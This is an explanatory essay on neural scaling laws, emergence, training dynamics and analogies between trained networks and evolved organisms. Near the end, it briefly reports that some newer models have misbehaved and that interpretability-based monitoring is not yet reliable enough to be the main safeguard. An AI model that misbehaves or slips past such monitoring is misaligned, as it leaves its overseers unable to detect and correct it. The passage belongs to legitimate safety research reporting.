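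Cagnetta and colleagues have a theory for the case where data, rather than model size or compute, limits performance. The correlation between two tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β). Estimates of it from P tokens have random errors proportional to P^(−1/2), so the correlation is detectable only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). The avoidable uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, falls as n^(−γ). They assume that the network quickly learns to make good use of all the context within the detectable distance. The reducible loss then falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

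They measured both exponents on two datasets and compared the prediction with the loss curves of small transformers trained from scratch.

| Dataset | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Fall in reducible loss with 10 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (artificial children's stories) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 35% |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 28% |

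The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within their error ranges over most of the data, although the theory has no parameters fitted to the loss curves. It also predicts how the loss at each context length depends on the amount of data. After rescaling by powers of n, the curves for different context lengths fell approximately on one curve.

The prediction depends partly on trained networks. Cagnetta and colleagues couldn't estimate γ by counting long sequences of tokens, because there are too many possible sequences, so they estimated it from the losses of trained models at different context lengths. Several architectures gave similar values, which supports their view that γ is a property of the text.

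The test also covers a narrow range, since even with the most data the detectable distance was only a few tens of tokens. In WikiText, correlations decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the exponent might change with more data. Cagnetta and colleagues say it is an open question whether their account holds for models trained on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

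If the theory is right, the loss follows a power law because language has no characteristic scale. Correlations between words fall as a power of the distance between them, as they do between the cells of a magnet at its critical point. The network contributes by learning quickly within the available context. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and networks with fixed features to fail at this.

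### Loss curves of the same shape

The scaling law describes the loss at the end of training, but the way loss changes during training can be just as regular. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million weights on chess games and small images. They gave each model the most compute-efficient number of tokens for its size. They subtracted the estimated irreducible loss from each loss curve, divided the remaining loss by its final value, and plotted the result against the fraction of training completed.

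The curves for all sizes fell almost exactly on top of one another. With a constant learning rate, they differed about as much as runs of the same model with different seeds. When the learning rate decreased to zero, the differences between sizes were smaller than the variation between seeds for up to the last half of training. Qiu and colleagues call this supercollapse.

Some of this precision comes from the method. Dividing each curve by its own final value forces all of them to end at 1, and removes random variation that affects both the end of a run and the period just before it. But the method doesn't make every set of curves match. In the chess experiment, the curves did not match when the number of tokens grew as N^1.2 instead of the estimated best N^1.02.

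A short calculation explains the collapse for a constant learning rate. Suppose the reducible loss of a model with p weights after t tokens is t^(−μ) + p^(−ν), in suitable units. Making the best use of compute requires μt^(−μ) = νp^(−ν) at the end of training, so the two terms always end in the same ratio, r = ν/μ. After a fraction x of training, the reducible loss divided by its final value is

(rx^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1).

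The number of weights cancels out. For example, if μ and ν are both 0.35, then after a tenth of its training, every model's reducible loss is 62% above its final value. If the learning rate decreases during training, the curve changes shape and no longer follows a simple formula. Qiu and colleagues use a separate model of the noise in gradient descent to explain why the collapse still occurs.

This result helps explain why networks of different widths became less alike during training in Vyas and colleagues' experiments. Those networks all trained for the same time, so the effects of finite width built up. Qiu and colleagues trained larger networks for longer, which kept the two sources of error in proportion. But their models span only a factor of eight in size, so the result is much weaker evidence about the largest models than about small ones.

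### Patterns in features and in the order of learning

Simple laws also describe a few internal properties of networks. The clearest example is neural collapse, which Simon and colleagues attribute to Papyan and others in 2020. At the end of training, an image classifier's last hidden layer gives nearly the same vector to all images of the same class. The average vectors of the classes are also equally far apart, so three averages form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two averages, measured from their common centre, is −1/(C − 1), whatever the images show.

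Symmetry explains this arrangement well. If all classes have the same number of examples, exchanging the labels of two classes doesn't change the form of the training problem, so an arrangement that treats all classes alike is a natural solution. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that this arrangement minimizes the usual classification loss with a small amount of weight decay. But the law describes only how the network arranges its answers, not how it recognizes a cat. It is less clear how the law would apply to language, where the same context can have many continuations.

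Another regularity, the neural feature ansatz, concerns the first layer. If W is the layer's weight matrix, WᵀW is roughly proportional to the average of ggᵀ over the data, where g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input. The layer thus amplifies the input directions that most affect the output. Simon and colleagues call the rule inexact, but it often predicts the top eigenvectors of WᵀW very accurately. It has only partial theoretical explanations.

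The path of training can be simple too, at least in linear networks. With suitable data and initial weights, learning separates into independent patterns, each of which behaves like the two-weight network with a = w. If s is the strength of a pattern in the data and u is how much of it the network has learned, then

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Learning starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. If u starts at 0.001, patterns with strengths 2, 1 and ½ are half learned at times 1.9, 3.5 and 6.2. So at any moment the network is mainly learning a few patterns, even if it has millions of weights. This is a form of separation of scales, and it works best when the strengths are far apart. Nonlinear networks often learn simpler functions first too, though natural data rarely have such clear gaps between strengths.

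Different architectures can also arrive at nearly the same result. Simon and colleagues report that transformer-based and convolutional image generators produce almost identical images when they start from the same random noise. Internal features also seem to become more similar as models improve, but recent work has found that this apparent convergence depends crucially on how similarity is measured.

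### Where the laws stop

A forecast of a model's loss is much less informative about what the model can do, though its average performance across many abilities may still follow a regular pattern. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) rewrote several tests as text prediction and found that average performance on them followed a single curve against validation loss, even for models trained on repeated or paraphrased data.

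Individual abilities are less regular. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that performance on some tasks gets worse with scale, and argues that no simple family of formulas covers all the patterns. The paper's alternative, a neural network trained to extrapolate accuracy from a model's earlier results, had an average error of 2.04% on 66 tasks. This suggests outcomes are partly predictable even without a simple law.

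Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they found that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests follows a simple power law in the training budget, for models with up to 17 billion weights. But this holds only for a fixed ratio of tokens to weights and for the tests they chose, so it doesn't contradict the finding that other tasks behave differently.

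Even a smooth average can hide diverging trends. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) trained 255 models and compared their progress on different kinds of text and questions. As compute increased, performance on different academic subjects became more equal. The gaps between regional dialects of English changed depending on the number of speakers. Some behaviours related to AI risk became more common during training, while others did not.

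The constants in a scaling law also depend on the data and on how the loss is measured. Kaplan and colleagues note that some of their constants have no fundamental meaning because they depend on how the text is split into tokens. When they tested models on kinds of text that differed from the training data, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount. Models with a new architecture or dataset may therefore follow a law of the same form, but engineers have to fit the constants again.

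### Apparent jumps

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes a well-known example, the addition of three-digit numbers. Accuracy was 1% for a model with 6 billion weights, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. Researchers called such abilities emergent because the performance of smaller models did not predict them.

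The scoring method can produce such a jump. Suppose each answer has four digits and counts as correct only if all four are right, and that errors in the digits are independent. Accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to getting 32%, 53% and 95% of the individual digits right. The model improves steadily with each step in size, but the probability of getting all four digits right stays small until each digit is fairly reliable.

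Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* describes the same effect in its models. Below about 10^21 operations of training compute, strict test scores stay near chance while the probabilities assigned to the correct answers improve smoothly. Krakauer and colleagues note that other studies question how many jumps this effect explains. The effect does not explain the results of Zhao and colleagues, in which training runs split into successful and unsuccessful groups even when measured by loss.

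Krakauer and colleagues argue that emergence requires a new description of the system, in terms of a few large-scale variables, that predicts its behaviour without the microscopic details. They say that neither a jump nor a surprising ability is enough by itself to show emergence. For a language model, one would have to find variables inside the network that explain an ability without reference to the individual weights. They list five possible kinds of evidence: a reorganization as the system grows, a phase transition, compressed internal representations, new basic elements for describing the data, and generalization to different tasks.

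They also distinguish systems such as gases and crystals, in which simple parts interact by simple rules, from systems that absorb structure from a complicated environment. Training adjusts every weight in a language model individually, and much of what the model can do may simply reflect its training text. A sudden improvement might then resemble a computer program that starts to work when someone adds the last line.

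One of their more promising examples is a transformer that seemed to form an internal representation of the Othello board after being trained only on lists of legal moves. This would count as emergence if the representation were compact and the network used it to choose moves. But another study concluded that the representation was a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the network uses it.

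Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that these abilities are genuinely emergent, in that they arise from cooperation among many simple, nonlinear parts and can't be derived from the behaviour of individual neurons. He cites a finding that changing one initial weight by about 10^(−10) can alter the result of training as much as redrawing all the initial weights at random.

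This sensitivity makes individual weights hard to predict, but it doesn't rule out a simple law. Gases follow simple laws even though the motions of their colliding molecules are also sensitive in this way. In Krakauer and colleagues' sense, an ability is emergent only if there is a simpler description that works, so being unable to derive it from individual neurons isn't enough.

By that standard, the scaling law is only a partial success. It predicts the loss without reference to individual weights, but engineers choose N and D before training, and neither describes what has formed inside the network.

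### Learning mechanics and its critics

Simon and colleagues see these laws as part of an emerging theory they call learning mechanics. They want it to predict, from first principles, how training changes a network's weights, internal features and performance. Like statistical mechanics, it would mainly describe large-scale averages and typical behaviour. They base their optimism on five developments: simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, useful limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, a better understanding of training settings, and patterns shared by very different networks.

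Simon and colleagues also point out that experiments on networks are unusually cheap and easy to repeat. They are not discouraged by decades without a complete theory, because major sciences have usually taken that long to develop and the most interesting networks are recent. In physics, laws such as Boyle's and Kepler's came before the theories that explained them, and the same might be true of scaling laws.

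Their claim is narrower than their paper's title might suggest, because they concede that most macroscopic statistics obey no simple, general law. They also write that theory plays little role in the everyday practice of deep learning.

Critics reply that learning mechanics has mostly explained results that experimenters already knew. They see one clear practical success, the rules for transferring settings such as the learning rate from small networks to large ones, but argue that experiments or much simpler calculations could have produced even those rules. They also object that a theory of averages can't show which algorithm a particular network has learned, so even if it succeeded, it would not be a theory of deep learning.

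Simon and colleagues point to other uses, including scaling laws that guide spending on compute, new optimizers, and methods for tracing a network's behaviour to its training data. The scaling laws are weak support for theory, because researchers found them by fitting curves to experiments. Scaling collapse can also reveal badly scaled settings in small networks whose final losses look normal, but the critics already grant applications to training settings.

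The critics therefore have the better case on usefulness so far. Their claim that the theory only explains known results is less convincing. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated an exponent without fitting it to the loss curves, and the central flow predicts the path of the weights in detail. Explaining a known law is also progress if the explanation has no adjustable parameters and could have turned out wrong.

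The two sides disagree less about the theory's scope than they seem to. Simon and colleagues leave the algorithms inside particular networks to interpretability research, though they hope learning mechanics will eventually explain why those algorithms form. The laws that currently work best describe loss, curvature and the geometry of features, and networks can match on all of these while differing widely in their particular abilities.

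## Trained networks compared with organisms shaped by selection

Two networks with the same loss can have different abilities, much as two animals of the same weight can live differently. Many researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, therefore compare networks with organisms instead of gases. For example, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) likens understanding a language model to studying organisms shaped by evolution.

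Selection keeps any inherited change that helps organisms reproduce. Over generations, this produces specialized parts, such as hearts and eyes, that depend on one another and on the order in which they arose. Averaging over the parts of a mouse reveals little about how it finds food. Training keeps changes that lower the loss, so by analogy a trained network should also consist of specialized parts shaped by their history. Researchers should then have to study those parts one by one. This argument takes Weaver's idea of organized complexity and adds selection to explain where the organization comes from.

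Language models have specialized parts, including retrieval heads and neurons with one main function. Organisms have specialized parts too, and some of their properties still follow simple large-scale laws, so specialization doesn't rule out such laws in language models.

Simon and colleagues use the comparison to divide the study of deep learning into three parts. They call learning mechanics its physics, interpretability its biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals its psychology. They think interpretability is still mostly qualitative because functions with a meaning are hard to describe mathematically. For example, nobody can write a formula for distinguishing cats from dogs in a photograph, which is why people train networks to do it.

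### Explaining structure by its history

Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, thinks her field should learn from evolutionary biology more than from neuroscience. Quanta Magazine (2025) quotes her version of a famous line by the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent." (Stochastic gradient descent is gradient descent on random batches of data.)

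In *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient in 2023, Saphra argues that researchers who examine only a finished network may wrongly infer a purpose for whatever they find. She compares this to a mistake Europeans made for centuries, when they regarded a bird that raised a cuckoo chick as a generous host. Knowing how cuckoos evolved makes it clear that the bird has been tricked.

A structure can exist without being useful. It may be left over from an earlier stage of training, like the human tailbone, or be a side effect, like the DNA that has no influence on the body. It may also have mattered mainly because it led to something else, as light sensing led to the eye. Early in training, language models behave like simple tables of short word sequences, and they learn other linguistic patterns later, so a remnant of the early stage could easily look important.

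One of Saphra's own projects shows how training history can settle a question. Her co-authors had fine-tuned text classifiers with different seeds and found that the results fell into clusters that generalized differently. The finished networks alone didn't show whether some runs were stuck in the worse cluster or only slower to leave it. Copies saved during training showed that networks near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it over time, while some others moved to the better one.

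Massive activations are another example. The channels they occupy depend on the random seed and stop changing early in training, so what these activations do can't explain why they appear in one channel rather than another.

Saphra doesn't claim that every explanation needs a history. People knew that eyes see and hearts pump blood long before Darwin, and researchers can show that a neuron responds to a certain kind of input by studying only the finished network. She also accepts that causal claims require experiments that change something.

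Independent work supports Saphra's worry about pleasing stories. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and the standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes similar errors in AI research. Several popular methods, including some that intervene on a network's parts, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives. An obvious control is the same network with its initial random weights, which is also the start of the training history that Saphra wants researchers to study.

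The evolutionary view is therefore compatible with a physics of training. Simon and colleagues, citing Saphra, hope that learning mechanics can do for the study of mechanisms inside networks what evolutionary theory does for biology.

### Laws of growth and metabolism

The bacterium *E. coli* has more than 4,000 genes, but Matthew Scott, Terence Hwa and colleagues showed in *Interdependence of Cell Growth and Gene Expression* (2010) that its growth rate follows a law with very few variables. They divided the cell's protein into three parts. The first belongs to the ribosomes, which make all the cell's protein. The second takes in and processes nutrients. The third does everything else, and its share of the total stays fixed.

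Let R be the ribosomes' share of the protein, P the share that handles nutrients, and g the growth rate. Ribosomes limit how fast the cell can make protein, so g = a(R − R₀), where a is the speed of a ribosome and R₀ is a small inactive share. Nutrient supply has to keep up, so g = bP, where b measures the quality of the food. The two shares add up to a constant, C. Solving for g gives

g = (C − R₀) × ab/(a + b).

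This accounts for two experimental results that seem to conflict. In richer food, the cells grow faster and contain a larger share of ribosomes. When an antibiotic slows the ribosomes, their share also rises, but the cells grow more slowly. Both relations are straight lines. When biologists force a cell to make a useless protein, which reduces C, the law predicts that growth will fall in a straight line and stop when the useless protein makes up C − R₀ of the total, a little under half. At 10%, growth should fall by about a fifth. Measurements agree.

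The growth law can't predict when a cell divides or where a given molecule will be, so it doesn't replace a simulation like that of the minimal cell. It also holds only for steady growth, after the cell has had time to adjust its protein shares. The law holds because the cell regulates those shares, and selection produced that regulation.

In a second biological law, an animal's energy use B grows as a power of its body mass M, B ∝ M^b. Max Kleiber reported in 1932 that b was about 3/4. An older argument gives 2/3, because heat escapes through the skin and an animal's surface grows as the 2/3 power of its volume. In 1997, West, Brown and Enquist derived 3/4 from the geometry of the branching vessels that supply the body. An elephant weighs about 100,000 times as much as a mouse, so it should use about 5,600 times as much energy if b is 3/4 and about 2,200 times as much if b is 2/3.

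Biologists still disagree about the exponent relating metabolic rate to body mass. For mammals, White and Seymour (2003) obtained a value close to 2/3 after correcting for body temperature and leaving out certain groups. Kolokotrones and colleagues (2010) found that the data curve on a log-log plot, so no single exponent fits the whole range. The exponents of neural scaling laws also depend on the fitting method, and the data sometimes curve slightly. Both regularities are real and useful, but they aren't enough on their own to identify the mechanism.

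### Fewer dimensions through evolution

In *Macroscopic Theory for Evolving Biological Systems Akin to Thermodynamics* (2018), Kunihiko Kaneko and Chikara Furusawa argue that selection may create the conditions for simple laws. They simulated cells as networks of chemical reactions and repeatedly selected the fastest-growing ones. Before selection, changes in the environment altered the cells' chemistry in many independent directions. After selection, most of the response lay along a single direction closely related to growth.

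Real bacteria behave similarly. When researchers expose *E. coli* to heat, salt or starvation, the activity of thousands of genes changes. A more severe version of the same stress multiplies all these changes by roughly the same factor, which is close to the ratio of the two changes in growth rate. One macroscopic variable, growth rate, thus predicts much of the response of thousands of genes. The relation is looser across different kinds of stress.

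Kaneko and Furusawa attribute this to robustness. A cell that grows well despite random disturbances must recover quickly from most of them, so evolution has produced a separation of scales in which recovery is fast in nearly all directions and slow in only one or a few.

Training also optimizes one quantity, so a similar reduction might occur in neural networks. The first gradient step points mostly along a single direction. Later training has no comparable gap between one dominant direction and the rest, because patterns in natural data range continuously from easy to hard. The bacterial result shows that optimization can simplify a system's responses, but whether it does so in a particular network has to be measured.

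### Power laws from design

At a critical point, power laws arise because no scale is special. Jean Carlson and John Doyle argued in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999) that power laws also arise when evolution or an engineer adapts a system with limited resources to withstand common shocks.

The main example is a forest on a grid. Sparks land more often in some places than in others, and a fire burns every tree connected to the one it starts in. To save as many trees as possible, a forester leaves rows of cells empty as firebreaks, close together where sparks are common and far apart where they are rare. The forest can then be much denser than a randomly planted one and still lose few trees on average. Most fires are small, but a spark that lands where sparks are rare burns a huge block, so the distribution of fire sizes has a heavy tail.

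A short calculation gives the power law. Suppose shock i has probability pᵢ, and devoting resources rᵢ to protection limits its damage to 1/rᵢ. The expected damage is Σ pᵢ/rᵢ. If total resources are fixed, expected damage is lowest when rᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ. A shock that is 100 times rarer then does ten times as much damage, so probability is inversely proportional to the square of the damage.

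Such a system is fragile if the shocks change. Suppose 99% of shocks hit region A and 1% hit region B, and there are 11 units of resources to divide between them. The best plan puts about 10 units in A and 1 in B.

| Plan | Expected damage, 99% of shocks in A | Expected damage, 99% of shocks in B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units on A, 1 on B | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| 5.5 units on each | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The optimized plan results in 40% less damage than the even plan under the expected conditions, but more than five times as much when the conditions reverse.

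A network's training loss is also an average that counts each situation in proportion to its frequency, so we should expect training to devote most of a network's capacity to common situations and cover rare ones less well. The forest and trained layers are also alike in that their performance depends on arrangement. Replanting the same trees at random removes the firebreaks, just as shuffling a layer's weights usually removes the heavy tail of its spectrum.

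The super weight is only weak evidence for the theory. It seems to fit because some language models survive the loss of thousands of other large weights but not of that one. But ordinary training doesn't delete weights, so the theory gives no reason to expect protection against deletion, and it doesn't predict that the weakness would be a single weight. A heavy tail in a spectrum is not much better evidence. Testing the theory in a network would require measuring how often different situations occur and how badly the network handles each.

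Carlson and Doyle's model forest shows that a system with specialized parts can still follow simple laws. Each firebreak has a specific position, and moving one can be disastrous, yet fire sizes follow a regular statistical pattern.

### Gradient descent and natural selection

Gradient descent adjusts all the weights of a single network at once, following a slope calculated from the data. Selection instead acts on a population whose members differ. Mutations arise whether or not they would help, and variants that leave more offspring become more common.

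The two processes are closer mathematically than this description suggests. Russell Lande showed in 1979 that, under some simplifying assumptions, the average traits z of a population change in each generation by

Δz = G∇ln W,

where W is the population's average fitness and G is a matrix of the inherited variation in the traits. The population also climbs a slope, but G limits where it can go. A trait that doesn't vary can't change, however useful a change would be. If arm length and leg length vary together, selection for longer arms also lengthens the legs.

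Gradient descent has no such restriction, because it can move any weight whose gradient isn't zero. In the limit of small steps on the full dataset, called gradient flow, the loss changes at the rate −Σ(∂L/∂θᵢ)², so every weight that moves helps to lower it. In evolution, a harmful gene can spread because it lies next to a useful one on a chromosome, but nothing quite like this happens in gradient flow. Real training can move some weights in directions that don't lower the loss, because batches are random and most optimizers average over past gradients.

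Training and selection also have different targets. The loss on a fixed set of text depends only on the network's weights, whereas an animal's fitness depends on its rivals, predators and prey as well as its own traits. And training a network to predict text doesn't reward it for leaving copies of itself, so we can't infer from the analogy that networks will acquire an animal's drive to survive and reproduce.

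Several of Saphra's inferences still hold despite these differences because they require only a process that improves an existing system in small steps. In such a process, what forms early affects what can form later, and the final structure depends partly on accidents at the start. Common situations shape the system more than rare ones, and a feature's presence is only weak evidence that it is currently useful.

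Structures that a network no longer uses can persist, although weight decay slowly removes them. With the AdamW optimizer, a weight that no longer affects the loss shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηβ at each step, where η is the learning rate and β is the decay coefficient. If η is 0.0003 and β is 0.1, the weight takes about 23,000 steps to halve. Learning rates usually fall towards the end of training, so a structure that becomes useless late in training may hardly shrink.

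### Replaying the tape

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould expected that replaying the history of life from the beginning would produce a different outcome each time. Richard Lenski and colleagues have run a small version of this experiment since 1988, with 12 populations of *E. coli* descended from the same ancestor. All 12 became much fitter, and their average fitness rose over 50,000 generations, following a power law. But only one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate when oxygen is present, and that took about 31,500 generations.

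Training runs show the same contrast. The average loss barely depends on the random seed, but in some experiments only a fraction of the runs learned to add long numbers. Researchers can also check whether the same parts form inside the networks each time.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five networks that differed only in their random seed. They recorded every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one network, found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others. They then subtracted the highest correlation between the original neuron and random mixtures of the other network's neurons. They called a neuron universal if this difference, averaged across the other networks, was above 0.5.

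Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium passed, or about 1.3%. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT2-small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M is about the same size as GPT2-small.

These networks had the same architecture and training data, which should make matches more likely. However, the threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, and matching neurons one to one misses any feature that another network spreads over several neurons. The result therefore shows that individual neurons rarely recur, but not how many features do.

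The neurons that do recur are unusually easy to interpret. They are inactive most of the time and respond strongly to something specific, such as a medical text or a comma just before the current token. Eighteen of the 26 letters each have a universal neuron that responds to them. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five networks through training and found that universal neurons appear early and become more numerous. More than 80% were still universal at the next stage examined, and removing universal neurons raised the loss significantly.

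Whole layers were much more alike across networks than individual neurons were. In all five GPT2-medium networks, neurons that make a particular set of tokens more likely become increasingly common after the middle layers. Near the final layer, the mix shifts suddenly towards neurons that make such a set less likely. Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion weights. One can therefore predict roughly what kinds of neurons a layer will contain, but not what a given neuron will do.

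### Similar representations from different parts

Different networks might also represent the same relationships between inputs, even if they use different neurons. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They reported convergence even between models trained on images and models trained on text.

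One of Huh and colleagues' measures uses 1,024 images with captions. A vision model assigns each image a vector, and a language model assigns each caption a vector. For every image, they find the ten nearest other images in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its own in the language model, then count how many of those captions belong to those images. Two unrelated models would share about 1% of these neighbours. The best pairs of models shared about 16%, which is far above chance but far from full agreement.

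*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that model size can inflate such scores in two ways. First, many measures compare the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once, and even unrelated vectors score above zero on these measures if they have many entries relative to the number of inputs. Second, researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance than with two small models.

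To correct the score, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so they no longer match the images, and repeat the whole calculation many times. They count only the part of the real score that exceeds what shuffling typically produces. Across 204 pairs of models, the correction greatly weakened the evidence for global convergence. For one widely used global measure, the correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the measure based on shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

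*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once. Counting shared neighbours is local and ignores distances, while the other measures are global and depend on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it finds the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs (a minimum spanning tree), then counts the links that two models share. After the same correction for chance, this overlap also generally grew with model capacity.

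The new measure is partly local, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour. These links make up at least half of the tree, so some of the agreement may again be local.

You and colleagues then gave shared links less weight if the two models disagreed about their length. A 10% disagreement reduces a link's weight by only 9% under a tolerant setting, but by more than 99.99% under a moderate one. As the setting became stricter, agreement fell and more capable models lost their advantage, at both the local and the global scale. Independently trained networks could hardly be expected to agree under the strictest setting, where even a 0.01% disagreement removes more than 60% of the weight. But both groups agree that networks converge much more on which inputs are related than on exact distances.

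This is compatible with few neurons being universal, because swapping the neurons in a layer, or rotating the whole set of vectors, leaves every input's neighbours the same. The recurring property belongs to many neurons together, much as a bacterium's share of ribosomes can be predictable without the position of each ribosome being predictable.

Simon and colleagues compare the similarities between networks' representations to convergent evolution, in which species that face similar problems arrive at similar solutions. Sharks and dolphins, for instance, have similar shapes because both swim fast through water. Representations may likewise converge because the data have a common structure. If so, we would learn as much about images and language from these similarities as about networks.

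### The difficulty of a complete account

If details matter as much in networks as in organisms, a full explanation would have to cover an enormous number of parts. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly sought such an explanation by splitting models into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account has proved difficult. The team now prioritises safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months and describing models at different levels of abstraction. Translating a model's internal activity into text has proved easier, and Anthropic bases some of its monitoring on this, though the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

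Besides the difficulty, another reason for the change was that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and several have misbehaved in ways that call for investigating what happened inside them. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), to focus on problems it considers critical to making advanced AI go well.

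Cammarata is more hopeful about understanding networks part by part. Almost no neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier that early interpretability researchers studied closely, was easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret with ordinary improvements in architecture and no change in size or training data. If so, much of the apparent tangle came from a design that engineers could fix, rather than inevitably from learning by small steps.

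Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, knowing what each one does is far from knowing how millions of them work together. But the lack of a complete account doesn't count against large-scale laws. Biologists don't have a complete account of *E. coli*, yet they can predict how much a useless protein will slow its growth.
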